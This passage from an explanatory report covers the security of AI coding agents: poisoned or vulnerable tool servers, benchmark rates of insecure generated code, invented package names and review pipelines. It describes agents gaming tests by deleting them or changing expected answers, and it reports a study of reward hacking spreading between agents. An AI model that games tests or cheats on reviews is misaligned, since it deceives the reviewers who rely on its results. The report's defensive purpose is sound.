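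A much larger study, *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026), scanned the code of 14,353 servers from the official registry and found no poisoning. The scan looked for known patterns, so it could miss disguised instructions, and it covered a different set of servers more than a year later. The true rate of poisoning remains uncertain. Ordinary weaknesses are easier to establish, and after correcting for false alarms, Kraishan estimated that about 7.6% of servers had a serious one, most often accepting network connections without proper authentication.

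These rates are a good reason to connect an agent to few servers. If each server had an independent 7.2% chance of an ordinary vulnerability, an agent with ten servers would have about a 53% chance of connecting to at least one vulnerable server. In practice, servers aren't chosen at random, but Kraishan found almost no relationship between a project's GitHub stars and its number of flaws, so popularity is a poor way to choose them.

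Reviewing a server once is not enough either. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one version, 40.6% had changed their description or destination without changing their identifiers, and 4.2% had moved to a different host under the same name. Most of the moves were probably routine, but neither the registry nor the agent could distinguish them from a takeover. The registry doesn't record versions of the tool descriptions. Deployers should therefore pin the package version and host, keep a copy of the approved tool descriptions, and require new approval when any of these change.

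Two harmless-looking tools can also be dangerous together. *Agent Smith in Action* (2026) analysed 10,121 servers, tested a sample of 150 reported problems in a sandbox, and confirmed 124 of them. One case combined a tool that could write files with one that could run them. A deployer should review all the tools available in a session, including those from different servers, and remove any the task doesn't need.

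Each remaining server should have its own narrow credential. The booking company's staging service, for example, can look up one appointment at a time but has no operation for exporting the whole table. A flaw in it would expose only made-up records, and it holds no password for any other system.

### When permissions are too tight

Nobody can fully predict what access a bug fix will need. An error on the login page may come from a shared library in another repository, or appear only with a particular record in staging. An agent without the necessary access will stop or produce a worse fix.

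Tighter permissions can leave more tasks unfinished. In PORTICO's tests on 37 coding tasks, many of which needed access beyond the starting set, agents succeeded in 21% of runs with only their initial permissions, 87% when they could request more, and 97% with a fixed, broader allowlist. A ten-point difference would mean about six more unfinished fixes a week for the booking company, although its bugs may need extra access less often than tasks chosen to test such access. In a smaller set of runs on real projects, agents completed 31 of 42 tasks with PORTICO and all 42 when permissions never expired. Some permissions ended too early, and some agents didn't ask for new ones. Santos-Grueiro didn't measure how long the contracts took to write.

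Requiring a separate access request is easier to justify for some permissions than for others. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) recommends standing permissions for routine, reversible work and stricter ones that adapt to the risk when the stakes are high. The booking company can let its agent read the whole repository from the start, because approving files one by one would add little protection and bring back the fatigue of constant approval prompts. Tasks need write access to staging less often, so requesting it separately adds little work.

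The company should log refused requests for the first few weeks. If developers keep approving the same harmless request, the company can make it a standing permission, and it can remove rights that no task has used. The refusal message should explain how to request access, and the agent should be able to continue with other work while it waits. Otherwise, a frustrated developer may paste a personal token into the sandbox, which would give the agent far more access than it requested.

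## How often generated code is insecure

Even with narrow credentials, the booking company's agent could open a pull request with code that would let one customer read another's appointments, so reviewers need to know how often to expect such flaws. Published estimates of how often generated code is insecure range from about 12% to more than 80%, mostly because researchers tested different kinds of code in different ways.

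In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) built 450 programming tasks from 150 real vulnerabilities in seven languages. For each vulnerability, they took the flawed project and removed the functions around the flaw, the whole file, or a large part of the source tree. An agent then had to write the missing code from a description that never mentioned security. Each agent had one attempt per task and no internet access.

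Afterwards the researchers ran hidden functional tests to check that the code worked and hidden security tests to attack it. They kept a vulnerability only if the original code passed the functional tests but failed the security tests, and the repaired code passed both. They also pasted the repair into the flawed code as comments and dropped any task whose security tests then passed, because those tests were only matching text.

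The agents, running six models, produced working code for 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks, but code that was both working and secure for only 16.4% to 25.1%. Claude Fable 5 had the highest combined rate. Kimi-K3 had the lowest, although it produced working code most often. Several of the researchers work for Alibaba, whose Qwen model helped write the tasks and was also tested, but it ranked only third.

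### From the request to the failing test

One task comes from LocalAI, an open-source program for running AI models on a server. Users can install a model from an address, which may point to a file on the server's own disk. The program should read only files inside its models folder.

1. The agent had to write, among other things, a function that fetches whatever an address points to. For a local file, the function had to follow any links to the file's real location and then read it.
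2. GPT-5.6 Sol, running in Codex, wrote a function that did this for any file on the disk.
3. The agent tried its function on files inside the models folder, and it worked.
4. The code passed all 12 hidden functional tests.
5. The 11 hidden security tests tried to install models from places outside the folder, including a system file that lists user accounts. The program returned the contents every time, so all 11 tests failed.

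In simplified form, the function needed one more line:

```
path = real_location(address)
if path is outside models_folder: refuse     (the missing line)
return contents of path
```

The security tests examine only what the program returns, so any correct version of the check would pass. None of the six models included one. The benchmark has 18 other vulnerabilities that are ordinary *path traversal*, in which a user's input makes a program open a file it shouldn't. For those, the models' code worked in 88.0% of attempts and was also secure in 23.1%.

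### Which flaws agents leave in

This table pools the results of all six models. The examples are illustrative.

| Type of flaw | Example | Working and secure |
|---|---|---|
| Memory errors | Reading past the end of a list | 34.3% |
| File and path handling | Opening a file outside the permitted folder | 24.3% |
| Injection | Running a customer's text as a command | 23.9% |
| Unsafe loading of data | An uploaded file runs code when the program opens it | 19.0% |
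| Access control | Letting one customer cancel another's booking | 18.3% |
| Input validation | Accepting an appointment that ends before it starts | 14.6% |
| Server-side requests | Fetching any address a user supplies | 2.4% |
| Information exposure | Returning private fields along with public ones | 0.7% |

Wu and colleagues attribute the order to how much of each defence is ordinary good programming. A careful programmer checks that a list isn't empty before reading from it, whether or not anyone has mentioned security. But an agent can't tell from a function which customers may see which records, because somebody has to state that policy. Reviewers should therefore look especially closely at permissions, outgoing requests and the data in each response. The two lowest rates are based on only seven and eight vulnerabilities, so their exact values are unreliable.

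The agent's own tests are poor evidence of security. In one task, Kimi-K3 rebuilt a feature that imports settings from an uploaded archive. It wrote 33 checks and found and fixed a problem with corrupt archives, but it never tried a malicious one. The finished code passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests.

### Two other tests on real projects

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, introduced SusVibes, a benchmark of 186 Python features that developers had once implemented insecurely. They tested three agents with four models, all from 2025. SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet produced working code most often, for 57.0% of the tasks, but its code both worked and was secure for only 11.8%. SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro had the highest rate of code that was both working and secure, at 12.9%.

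Some of these flaws would be hard to notice in use. For example, an agent wrote a password check for the web framework Django that returned immediately when an account had no usable password. An attacker could use the faster reply to learn which usernames exist. The secure version runs a dummy check so that both cases take about the same time.

SusVibes starts each task from the code just before the repair, which may be long after somebody made the original mistake. For *SecureVibeBench*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) traced each flaw to the change that introduced it and gave agents the project as it stood just before. This left 105 tasks in C and C++, all involving memory errors. They ran a program that triggers the original flaw to check whether the agent had repeated it, and used a scanner to look for new flaws.

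The best combination, SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5, solved 23.8% of these tasks correctly and securely. The true figure may be slightly higher, because the researchers did not count any solution that triggered a new scanner warning, and some warnings are false alarms.

### Short functions and published files

Veracode, a software-security company, has tested more than 100 models on much smaller tasks. Its *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) describes 80 tasks, five for each combination of four languages and four types of flaw. In each task, the model completes one function from a comment describing it, and Veracode's own scanner checks the code for the flaw. Veracode tests the model alone, without an agent that could run the code and revise it.

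On average, 56% of the results pass. By language, Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026) gives pass rates of 63% for Python and 30% for Java, and the spring update had C# at 58% and JavaScript at 57%. The differences between types of flaw are larger, according to Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026):

| Type of flaw | What goes wrong | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
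| Weak cryptography | The code uses an outdated method of encryption | 87% |
| SQL injection | A user's input becomes part of a database command | 83% |
| Cross-site scripting | A user's input runs as code in somebody else's browser | 15% |
| Log injection | A user's input forges entries in a log file | 12% |

The pattern across types of flaw is more useful than the 56% average, which depends heavily on which flaws Veracode chose to test. A test of only the two flaws with the highest rates would have given about 85%, and a test of only the two with the lowest about 14%. The four rates average 49%, so the 56% figure must use a different weighting or set of models. Veracode benefits commercially from alarming results because it sells scanners and repair tools, several of which its press release recommends.

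Other researchers have scanned code that people published. Schreiber and Tippe (2025), in *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, searched GitHub in February 2024 for files with comments crediting one of four AI tools, in most cases ChatGPT. They collected 7,703 files in Python, JavaScript and TypeScript. CodeQL, a widely used scanner, detected at least one weakness in 861 (12.1%) of the 7,117 files they could analyse. Among Python files, the rate was 16.2% for those crediting ChatGPT and 18.5% for those crediting GitHub Copilot.

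These files came from models that are now well out of date. Developers who credit an AI tool in a comment may also be unrepresentative, and Schreiber and Tippe suspect that students and beginners are overrepresented among them.

### Why the rates differ so much

| Study | Code tested | Judged by | Insecure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Working solutions to tasks that developers once got wrong | Attacks on the running program | 72–82% |
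| Zhao and colleagues, combination with the highest working rate | Working solutions to tasks that developers once got wrong | Security tests | 79% |
| Veracode | Single functions that invite one of four flaws | Scanner | 44% |
| Schreiber and Tippe | Published files crediting an AI tool | Scanner | 12% |

The choice of tasks probably matters most. Much of the code in an ordinary project, such as a function that formats a date, offers little opportunity for a serious security flaw. The repository benchmarks contain only code where somebody has already made a mistake, and Wu and colleagues favoured the more difficult cases. Their rates apply to tasks with a known risk of security mistakes, so applying them to every pull request would greatly exaggerate the danger.

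The choice of test tasks can change which flaw models avoid more often. The models Veracode tested avoided SQL injection 83% of the time, but in Wu and colleagues' tests only 24% of working solutions to SQL injection tasks were secure. For cross-site scripting, the rates were 15% in Veracode's tests and 35% in Wu and colleagues'. Wu and colleagues' benchmark has only eight vulnerabilities of one type and six of the other, so neither order is reliable. A reviewer shouldn't skip database queries just because models usually pass Veracode's simple examples.

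Wu and colleagues found that agents produced less working code when they rebuilt a source tree instead of filling in a function, but the share of code that was both working and secure stayed roughly level for most models. For GPT-5.6 Sol, that share rose from 20.0% to 30.7%. The researchers suggest that when a model fills in a function, the surrounding code leads it to repeat the original design, including the flaw.

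Memorization may also raise the benchmark's failure rates. Security experts who read 120 failed attempts found that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol often reproduced the public project's original code, including its vulnerability. A company's private code isn't in the training data, so models might repeat old flaws less often when working on it. Nobody has measured how much memorization adds to the benchmark's failure rates.

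Scanners and attack tests make different errors. A scanner can flag harmless code, and it misses flaws that match none of its rules. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of Copilot's code in which CodeQL found the targeted weakness in 18% of samples, while people reading the same samples found it in 74%. The rate for published files may therefore be much too low. Attack tests raise fewer false alarms but find only the flaws that somebody wrote a test for.

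Suppose that 6 of the 60 pull requests the booking company's agent opens each week change code where a mistake could be exploited, such as logins, uploads or access to appointments. At Wu and colleagues' rates, four or five of those six would be vulnerable. This estimate is pessimistic because the company's tasks are probably easier than the benchmark's. Even so, the company should select pull requests for close security review based on the code they change, since flaws are likely to cluster in those six.

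### Comparison with human code

These rates don't show that agents write worse code than people do. All three repository benchmarks use only tasks where the original human code failed every security test, so an agent that succeeds a quarter of the time does better than that code. A fair comparison would have people and models write code for the same ordinary tasks.

The best matched comparison is by Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026), in *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*. They took 787,562 functions from open-source projects, gave the description of each to three AI models, and ran the same scanner on the human and AI versions. This table shows the share of functions with at least one security finding:

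| Language | Human | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 5.6% | 5.7–8.0% |
| Java | 3.0% | 6.1–19.6% |
| C | 8.9% | 6.7–9.4% |

The models did somewhat worse than people in Python, much worse in Java and about the same in C, even though their functions were roughly half as long and so had less room for mistakes. The types of flaw also differed. In C, human code had more buffer overflows, where a program writes past the end of its allotted memory, while the models' code had more race conditions, which depend on the exact timing of events.

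The comparison probably favours the human code somewhat. The human-written functions came from existing projects, where people may have reviewed and repaired them, while the models wrote first drafts without seeing the rest of the project. On the other hand, the scanner can't detect flaws in code it can't read, and 16% of one model's C functions were empty or malformed.

The models in the comparison are also old. Improta and colleagues later tested the newer Claude Opus 4.8 on 600 tasks, and the scanner found security problems in about a third. They had picked those tasks from functions especially prone to problems, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary code.

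Experiments with programmers haven't settled the question either. Schreiber and Tippe describe one in which people using an AI assistant wrote less secure code and felt more confident about it, and another in which people with an assistant did better. Both are several years old and tested assistants much weaker than today's agents.

### Whether newer models write safer code

Veracode says that the security of generated code has stopped improving. The average pass rate in its tests was 55% in its first report and is now 56%. *Is AI-Generated Code Secure?* (2026) reports that the best score fell from 72% to 68% in a year. These results are good evidence only about the four flaws tested, as judged by one scanner.

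Santos de Moura and colleagues reached a different conclusion in a broader test, finding that the newest release in every model family produced more code that was both working and secure than the oldest. They compared 32 models from seven families, with three successive releases from each, on 119 short tasks in five languages. Each model wrote 100 solutions per task, and the researchers ran all 380,800 programs against normal and hostile input.

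They also measured the gap between the share of code that worked and the share that was also secure. This gap matters because a model can raise the second share just by solving more tasks. In SusVibes, for example, replacing Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 3 Pro in SWE-agent doubled the share of tasks with working and secure code, from 6.5% to 12.9%. The share with working code also doubled, so a working solution was no more likely to be secure than before. That likelihood matters for review because reviewers mostly see solutions that work.

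All seven families narrowed this gap on at least one of the study's measures, but none closed it. Gemini 3.1 Pro didn't narrow the gap significantly when given only one attempt per task. Log injection remained a problem for most models, which supports Veracode's low score for that flaw. Some of the newest models from OpenAI and Google made memory and integer errors that earlier releases had avoided.

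*Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) also found that security improved with capability across thirteen current models. Frontier agents still wrote working but insecure code for about four in ten SusVibes tasks. In the original study, SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet did so for 45%.

Newer models can therefore be safer than older ones, at least for short functions, but a particular upgrade may not be an improvement. In *Securing AI-Generated Code*, Surikov (2026) gave four Claude models the same 26 prompts, and two scanners found nothing wrong with 46.9% of Sonnet 4.6's first drafts but only 34.8% of Sonnet 5's. This is weak evidence about the two models, because the study used so few prompts and didn't test whether the code worked. But a deployer can cheaply run a similar comparison on its own tasks before switching.

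### Asking for secure code

A user can tell the agent to write secure code. Wu and colleagues tested this instruction by repeating all 450 tasks with four of the models, adding one sentence that asked for code free of plausible vulnerabilities.

| Model | Working and secure, without the sentence | With the sentence | Change in working code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.7% | 46.2% | −1.5 points |
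| GLM-5.3 | 21.3% | 38.2% | +0.5 points |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 22.0% | 37.6% | +2.5 points |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 18.0% | 19.1% | −3.2 points |

Three of the four models improved a lot with the reminder, which takes almost no effort to add. These models could evidently avoid many of the flaws but didn't do so unprompted. Even with the reminder, every model failed to produce code that was both working and secure for more than half the tasks. The three that improved reached about 50% on memory errors, path handling and unsafe loading of data, but their scores stayed very low on server-side requests and information exposure.

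More elaborate instructions did less well in SusVibes, where the standard prompt already included a light reminder. Zhao and colleagues asked Claude 4 Sonnet to choose the likely risks from a list before it started coding. The share of solutions that both worked and were secure rose from 11.8% to 14.5%, but the share that worked, secure or not, fell from 57.0% to 50.0%. The agent chose about seven risks per task on average, when only one usually applied, and it often missed the right one. The researchers suspect that it concentrated on security at the expense of the feature. When they told it the correct type of flaw, 55.4% of its solutions worked and 15.1% were also secure. A newer model might handle these instructions better.

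Techniques that promise fewer scanner warnings also warrant caution, because Kadam found that security techniques reduced warnings far more often than they increased the share of code that was both working and secure. He compared 66 techniques for improving the security, speed or readability of code with simply generating several versions and keeping the one ranked highest automatically. Only one technique clearly beat this on its main goal, which is about as many as would be expected by chance.

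The booking company should add a general reminder to every request, since this takes little effort. It should also write down the policies that an agent can't infer from the code, such as "Customers may see only their own appointments" and "Open uploaded files only from the uploads folder." Neither benchmark tested rules this specific, but such rules supply the information that was missing in the LocalAI task, where no model guessed which files a user was allowed to read.

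## Reviewing generated changes before they are merged

Reminders and written policies reduce flaws in an agent's code, but some will still reach the pull request. A team can catch more of them by checking every change in a fixed order. Quick automatic checks come first, so nobody spends time reading a change that a program could have rejected in seconds.

| Step | What it catches | What it misses |
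|---|---|---|
| 1. Compare the changed files with the request | Edits nobody asked for | Flaws in files that had to change |
| 2. Scan for secrets | Keys and tokens in known formats | Passwords that look like ordinary text |
| 3. Check dependencies | Invented, very new or known-vulnerable packages | Malicious packages that look established |
| 4. Run static analysis | Known dangerous patterns | Missing permission checks, logic errors |
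| 5. Run tests the agent didn't write | Broken behaviour, and flaws somebody thought to test for | Anything no test covers |
| 6. Have a separate model review the change | Some logic errors and security flaws | Many flaws that depend on code in other files |
| 7. Have a named person approve it | Changes that break a policy or solve the wrong problem | Whatever the person has no time to read |

A pull request can also change the settings of the checks that run on it. The build server should therefore take those settings from the main branch, which the agent can't edit, and run the agent's code in a sandbox that holds no secrets.

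### Comparing the change with the request

Suppose the booking company asks its agent to prevent double bookings. The pull request changes the booking module, its tests, a build workflow and the *lockfile*, which records the exact version of every dependency. Only the module and test changes fit the request, so a program should flag the other two as needing an explanation. It shouldn't reject the pull request automatically, because the fix might need a newer library.

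OWASP recommends flagging changes to lockfiles, build settings and tests in every pull request from an agent, and naming the people who must approve changes to sensitive files. Reviewers should also open each changed file instead of relying on the agent's summary.

A reviewer may also see something different from what the computer runs, because some characters are invisible in most editors and others reverse the order in which text appears. A simple scan can find these characters.

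Checking which files changed can't reveal an unwanted edit inside a file that the agent had good reason to change. Small pull requests help, because a reviewer can read all of a 40-line change.

### Files that run automatically

Changes to some files deserve as careful a review as changes to login code, even when the edit looks routine. Programs run these files, or agents follow the instructions in them, without a person deciding at the time that they should.

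| File | When it takes effect | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Install script | Somebody installs the project | New commands or downloads |
| Build workflow | Somebody proposes or merges a change | New access to secrets, outside code without a fixed version |
| Container file | Somebody builds the image | A different base image, downloads, administrator rights |
| Agent instruction file | An agent starts work on the project | Instructions to skip checks or ignore certain files |

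Build workflows often use steps that other people publish. If a workflow refers to a step by a tag such as "v3", the step's owner can later move that tag to different code. OWASP advises naming the exact commit instead. It also recommends auditing existing instruction files for anything that weakens security.

Configuration can be dangerous even if it contains no commands. *The VibeSec Reckoning* (Koul, Moss and colleagues, 2026) describes two near misses at the consultancy Thoughtworks, where a team was extending a video tool that a colleague had built with AI. The AI recommended making the tool's file storage public and, when challenged, answered that every company does this. A service account had also been given a role that let it create access tokens for databases and other resources the tool didn't need. People caught both problems, but a fixed check that rejects public storage and that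 role would catch them every time. Koul and colleagues recommend giving the model written security rules and backing them with such checks.

### Secrets in the change

A secret scanner looks for strings in the format of a known key or token, and often for long random-looking strings. It should scan every commit on the branch, not just the final files, because a password that an agent adds in one commit and deletes in the next remains in the Git history. Once a live secret has reached the code host, the company should revoke it, because deleting the line doesn't remove copies.

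Secret scanners easily miss a password such as "summer-booking" because it looks like ordinary text. The better protection is to give the agent no secrets that it could copy into its code.

### Invented package names

Attackers can publish malicious code under package names that models have invented, then wait for somebody to install it. This is called *slopsquatting*. Publishing is free, and the main Python and JavaScript registries don't review first uploads. The attacker doesn't have to contact the victim or break into the model provider.

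In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) measured how often models invent package names. In April 2026, he gave about 40,000 Python and JavaScript programming questions to each of five models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned did not exist, and 2.2% to 3.4% of all answers contained at least one invented name.

These figures come from a follow-up in November 2026 that checked the names against the live registries. Churilov had earlier reported 4.6% to 6.1%, partly because he counted some correct names as invented. An earlier study used the same questions on models from 2024 and found averages of 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. The open model in Churilov's test now does about as well as the commercial ones, but the commercial models have barely improved.

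Smaller models still invent packages much more often. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight models, some with fewer than two billion parameters, and found that 24.7% of the Python packages they named were invented. Retrieval, which adds looked-up information to the prompt, reduced this to 11.5%. An agent that can search the package registry may therefore do better than Churilov's models, which answered without searching it.

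All five models Churilov tested invented the same 104 package names, so one malicious package could reach customers of several providers. So far, attackers seem to have exploited few of the invented names. Within about six months, somebody had registered 25 of the 2,282, or 1.1%. One of these packages had contained malware, but Churilov did not inspect the contents of most of the others. Models also suggested at least 23 names that had been used for malware before the registries removed it.

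Suppose the booking company's agent proposes five new packages a week and invents 4% of them. That makes about ten invented names a year, most of which would only cause a failed installation. Rarely, an invented name would match a malicious package, which could compromise every machine that installs the project.

### Checking dependencies

The obvious defence is to check that a package exists, but this isn't enough. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) found that half the names invented by small local models already belonged to low-quality or lookalike packages on PyPI, the Python registry. An existence check would pass all of them. Several checks work better together:

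- *An approved list.* The company's package mirror can refuse any name that isn't on the list, but somebody has to review each addition.
- *Age and history.* OWASP suggests suspicion towards packages less than 30 days old, those with few downloads, and those whose only maintainer has published nothing else. A minimum age gives other people time to discover malware, but a patient attacker can wait.
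- *Pinned versions.* The lockfile should name one exact version and a *hash*, a short code calculated from the package's contents. Changed contents then fail the check. Pinning doesn't help if the chosen version was malicious from the start.
- *Known vulnerabilities.* Models often suggest versions that were current in their training data. An audit tool can compare each version with public lists of flaws and stop the merge if it finds a serious one.

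Looking up a package is a more reliable way to check that it exists than asking the model. *Investigating Security Implications of Automatically Generated Code on the Software Supply Chain* (2025) tested simple prompts meant to reduce the number of invented packages and warned that they may not work well. One prompt reduced the number of packages in GPT-4o-mini's answers from 1,925 to 1,398, so the model may have left out useful packages as well as invented ones.

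The booking company's agent already needs approval to add a package. The request should show the reviewer the package's age, its maintainers and the agent's reason for requesting it. Otherwise the reviewer has only the name to judge by, and invented package names usually sound plausible.

### Static analysis and automatic repair

Static analysis is practical to run on every change and is good at finding familiar mistakes, such as a database command built from a user's input. It is much weaker at detecting that something is missing. In Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), *From Verdict to Diagnosis*, the scanner CodeQL was applicable to 21 vulnerable pull requests and found the intended flaw in none.

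A model can repair what the scanner finds. Surikov built a pipeline that does this for short Python programs:

1. A model writes the program.
2. Two scanners and a second call to the same model look for flaws.
3. The pipeline adds examples of real attacks and advice on fixing each type of flaw.
4. The model rewrites the program.
5. The scanners check it again.

Scanner findings fell by 42% when the rewriting model was given only the other model's findings, and by 57% when it was also given the scanners' findings. But between 15% and 22% of repairs introduced a new type of finding, depending on the model and the setup. Claude Opus 4.8 produced the cleanest first drafts, and these improved the least.

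The 57% figure probably overstates the gain in security, because the model saw warnings from the same scanners that then graded its work. Kadam's review of 628 studies found more broadly that optimising for one automatic measure encourages solutions that satisfy only that measure. In his own experiments, repair loops based on a code analyser beat generating several versions only on the analyser's count of issues, and a judging model rated the repaired code lower. An automatic repair should therefore count as a new change and go through every check again, including the functional tests.

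### Tests the agent didn't write

Passing tests prove little if the agent can edit them. For example, a test might log in as one customer, request another customer's appointment and check that the request is refused. If the agent's new code returns the appointment, the test fails. The agent can then get a passing result by fixing the code, but also by deleting the test, changing the expected answer or replacing the real permission check with a stand-in that always refuses.

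The build server should run the main branch's version of the tests against the agent's code, and flag any deleted test or any drop in the number of conditions tested. When an old test fails because the request deliberately changed how the program behaves, a person should approve the change to the test separately from the change to the code.

Keeping some tests hidden from the agent also helps, because it can't then write code to fit them. OWASP recommends that people write the tests for logins, permissions, input checks and cryptography. These should include hostile cases such as expired tokens, malformed requests and two customers booking the same slot at once.

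### How cheating spreads between agents

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied what happens when agents can see each other's work. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the faulty test.

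When agents using OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then gave agents a record of their teammates' submissions. Of the agents that saw a record containing a cheat marked "accepted", 94% also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Rejecting cheats did not reliably prevent further cheating. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw a cheat in the record went on to cheat. Perhaps they learned a working method from the record even when it was marked as forbidden.

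Warnings from honest teammates worked better if they came early. Without a warning, one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. One warning reduced this to 12, and two reduced it to 2. But once the record showed that a cheat had been accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

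These rates don't measure how often agents cheat in real projects, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and every problem had a test that code couldn't pass without cheating. They do suggest two easy precautions. Rejected code should stay out of any record that other agents read, and each task should start in a new conversation. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a second problem in the same conversation, compared with 39% when a new agent took over with the first agent's notes. Even without the earlier cheat, 32% cheated on the second problem.

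A deployer should also avoid telling agents that code will be accepted if it passes the tests. Of the 68 agents that worked alone and were told this, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of the 68 that worked in teams, were not told this and saw an empty record.

### A separate model as reviewer

Estimates of the share of flaws that AI reviewers find range from 8% to about 80%. The high figure comes from *Can AI find and repair insecure code?*, a study of code that developers had obtained from ChatGPT. The researchers used scanners and manual checks to confirm 56 flaws in C, C++ and C# files. Three models from 2025 detected 44 to 46 of them and repaired 42 to 44. A similar test in October 2024 had given rates of about 50%.

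This test was fairly easy, because a scanner had already found every flaw. The models also raised false alarms, in one case reporting several types of vulnerability in a harmless line that wrote a message to an error log.

Chen and colleagues set a harder task and checked whether reviewers gave the right reason for blocking a change. In one real pull request, the new code accepted a run's identifier from the user without checking that the run belonged to the user's project, so a user could reach another project's data. A reviewer blocked the change because of an unrelated problem with how the page displayed secrets, and fixing that problem would have left the serious flaw in place.

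On 31 vulnerable pull requests, the commercial reviewer CodeRabbit blocked 24 but identified the real flaw in only 16. PRGuard, the researchers' own tool, blocked 22 and identified the flaw in 22 when it ran on a DeepSeek model. The flaw was a missing check in 14 of the cases, of which CodeRabbit found three and PRGuard found nine. The comparison may favour PRGuard because another version of it had discovered 12 of the 31 cases.

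PRGuard first collects related code from the rest of the repository, then proposes possible flaws, and then tests each one against the code before reaching a verdict. The related code matters because the evidence for a flaw is often in a file that the pull request doesn't touch. CodeRabbit identified none of the seven flaws whose evidence was in such a file.

Ordinary bugs are difficult to find as well. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested AI reviewers on 174 Python pull requests that each introduced a known defect, usually a logic error. The projects had merged these changes, so people had missed the defects too.

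| Test | Reviewer | Identified | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Can AI find and repair insecure code?*, 56 flaws | Three 2025 models | 79–82% | Some, but no rate |
| Chen and colleagues, 31 vulnerable changes | CodeRabbit | 52% | 0 of 6 safe changes |
| Chen and colleagues, 31 vulnerable changes | PRGuard with DeepSeek | 71% | 4 of 50 safe changes |
| Pereira and colleagues, 174 defects | Best systems | About 33% | Not measured |
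| Pereira and colleagues, 174 defects | Gemini Code Assist | 8% | Not measured |

With GPT-5.5, PRGuard blocked five of the 50 safe changes. At a false-alarm rate of 8% to 10%, the booking company would get four or five false alarms a week among 54 sound pull requests. That is manageable if each alarm identifies a specific line and consequence.

The usefulness of a review tool's comments is a poor guide to how well it detects defects. Models acting as judges rated 78% of Gemini Code Assist's comments as useful, but the tool found few of the known defects. A company choosing a review tool should test it on old pull requests with known flaws. Pereira and colleagues also found that asking a model to criticise and revise its own review improved detection with every model they tried.

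The reviewer should be a different model from the one that wrote the code, or at least start without the conversation that produced the code, so that it doesn't share the assumptions made while writing it. It also needs access to the whole repository and the company's written policies. The pull request is untrusted text because it could contain instructions meant to sway the review.

### Whether a person still has to approve

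OWASP says that a person must review and approve all generated code before it is deployed, and that approval by an AI never replaces human review. Every change should have a human owner who is responsible for its security and maintenance.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre puts more emphasis on automation. Infosecurity Magazine's *RSA Conference* reports that a March 2026 blog post by the centre's chief technology officer for architecture called for AI review of all code, including code written by people. The post said that generated code currently poses intolerable risks for many organisations. Among other measures, it also recommended proof of where a model came from and fixed rules that limit what code can do even after an attacker has compromised it.

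A model can review every change and a person can still decide what gets merged. The difficulty is finding enough human attention, which neither an AI review nor a required click on "approve" supplies. Because the best AI reviewers find only a third of known defects, Pereira and colleagues conclude that AI should assist human reviewers and shouldn't decide what gets merged. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that 89% of the developers it surveyed check whether an AI reviewer's comments are valid. Checking the comments is a good habit, but it won't reveal flaws the AI missed.

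### When the number of pull requests doubles

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company that set out to double its output with AI. Between early 2025 and April 2026, average monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21 to 44. The researchers attribute a gain of about 1.5 times to developers' own use of AI but can't say how much of the rest came from it.

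| Measure | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests that an automatic reviewer checked | About 19% | About 84% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | About 39% | About 21% |

Pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. About half of all pull requests were still approved without comment. This pattern suggests that reviewers were looking less closely, although a reviewer may approve without comment after a careful reading.

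Open-source projects show a weaker version of the same trend. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that in AI developers' public repositories, someone other than the author had formally reviewed about 80% of pull requests without signs of AI use. The rate for AI-written pull requests was typically about eight percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, so a few very active people may explain it.

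At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests that reverted earlier changes did not rise. This is some evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but it provides almost no information about security, because teams revert a change when they notice that something has broken. If code lets one customer see another's appointments, it still works for everyone who uses it as intended, so nobody has a reason to revert it until somebody discovers the leak. Even then, the team may write a fix instead of reverting the change.

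The share can also stay level while the number of problems grows. The researchers estimate that reverts per developer rose by about 1.4 times, while all pull requests rose by 1.8 times. They also warn that reverts miss defects, incidents and maintenance problems.

The booking company can't review every pull request deeply, but it can choose where to spend its time. Reviewing 60 pull requests a week for nine minutes each takes nine hours. In the same time, the company could spend 45 minutes on each of the six that touch logins, uploads or access to appointments, and five minutes on each of the other 54. Changes to files that run automatically should also get the longer review. If the queue still grows, the company should slow the agent down.

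### How many flaws get through

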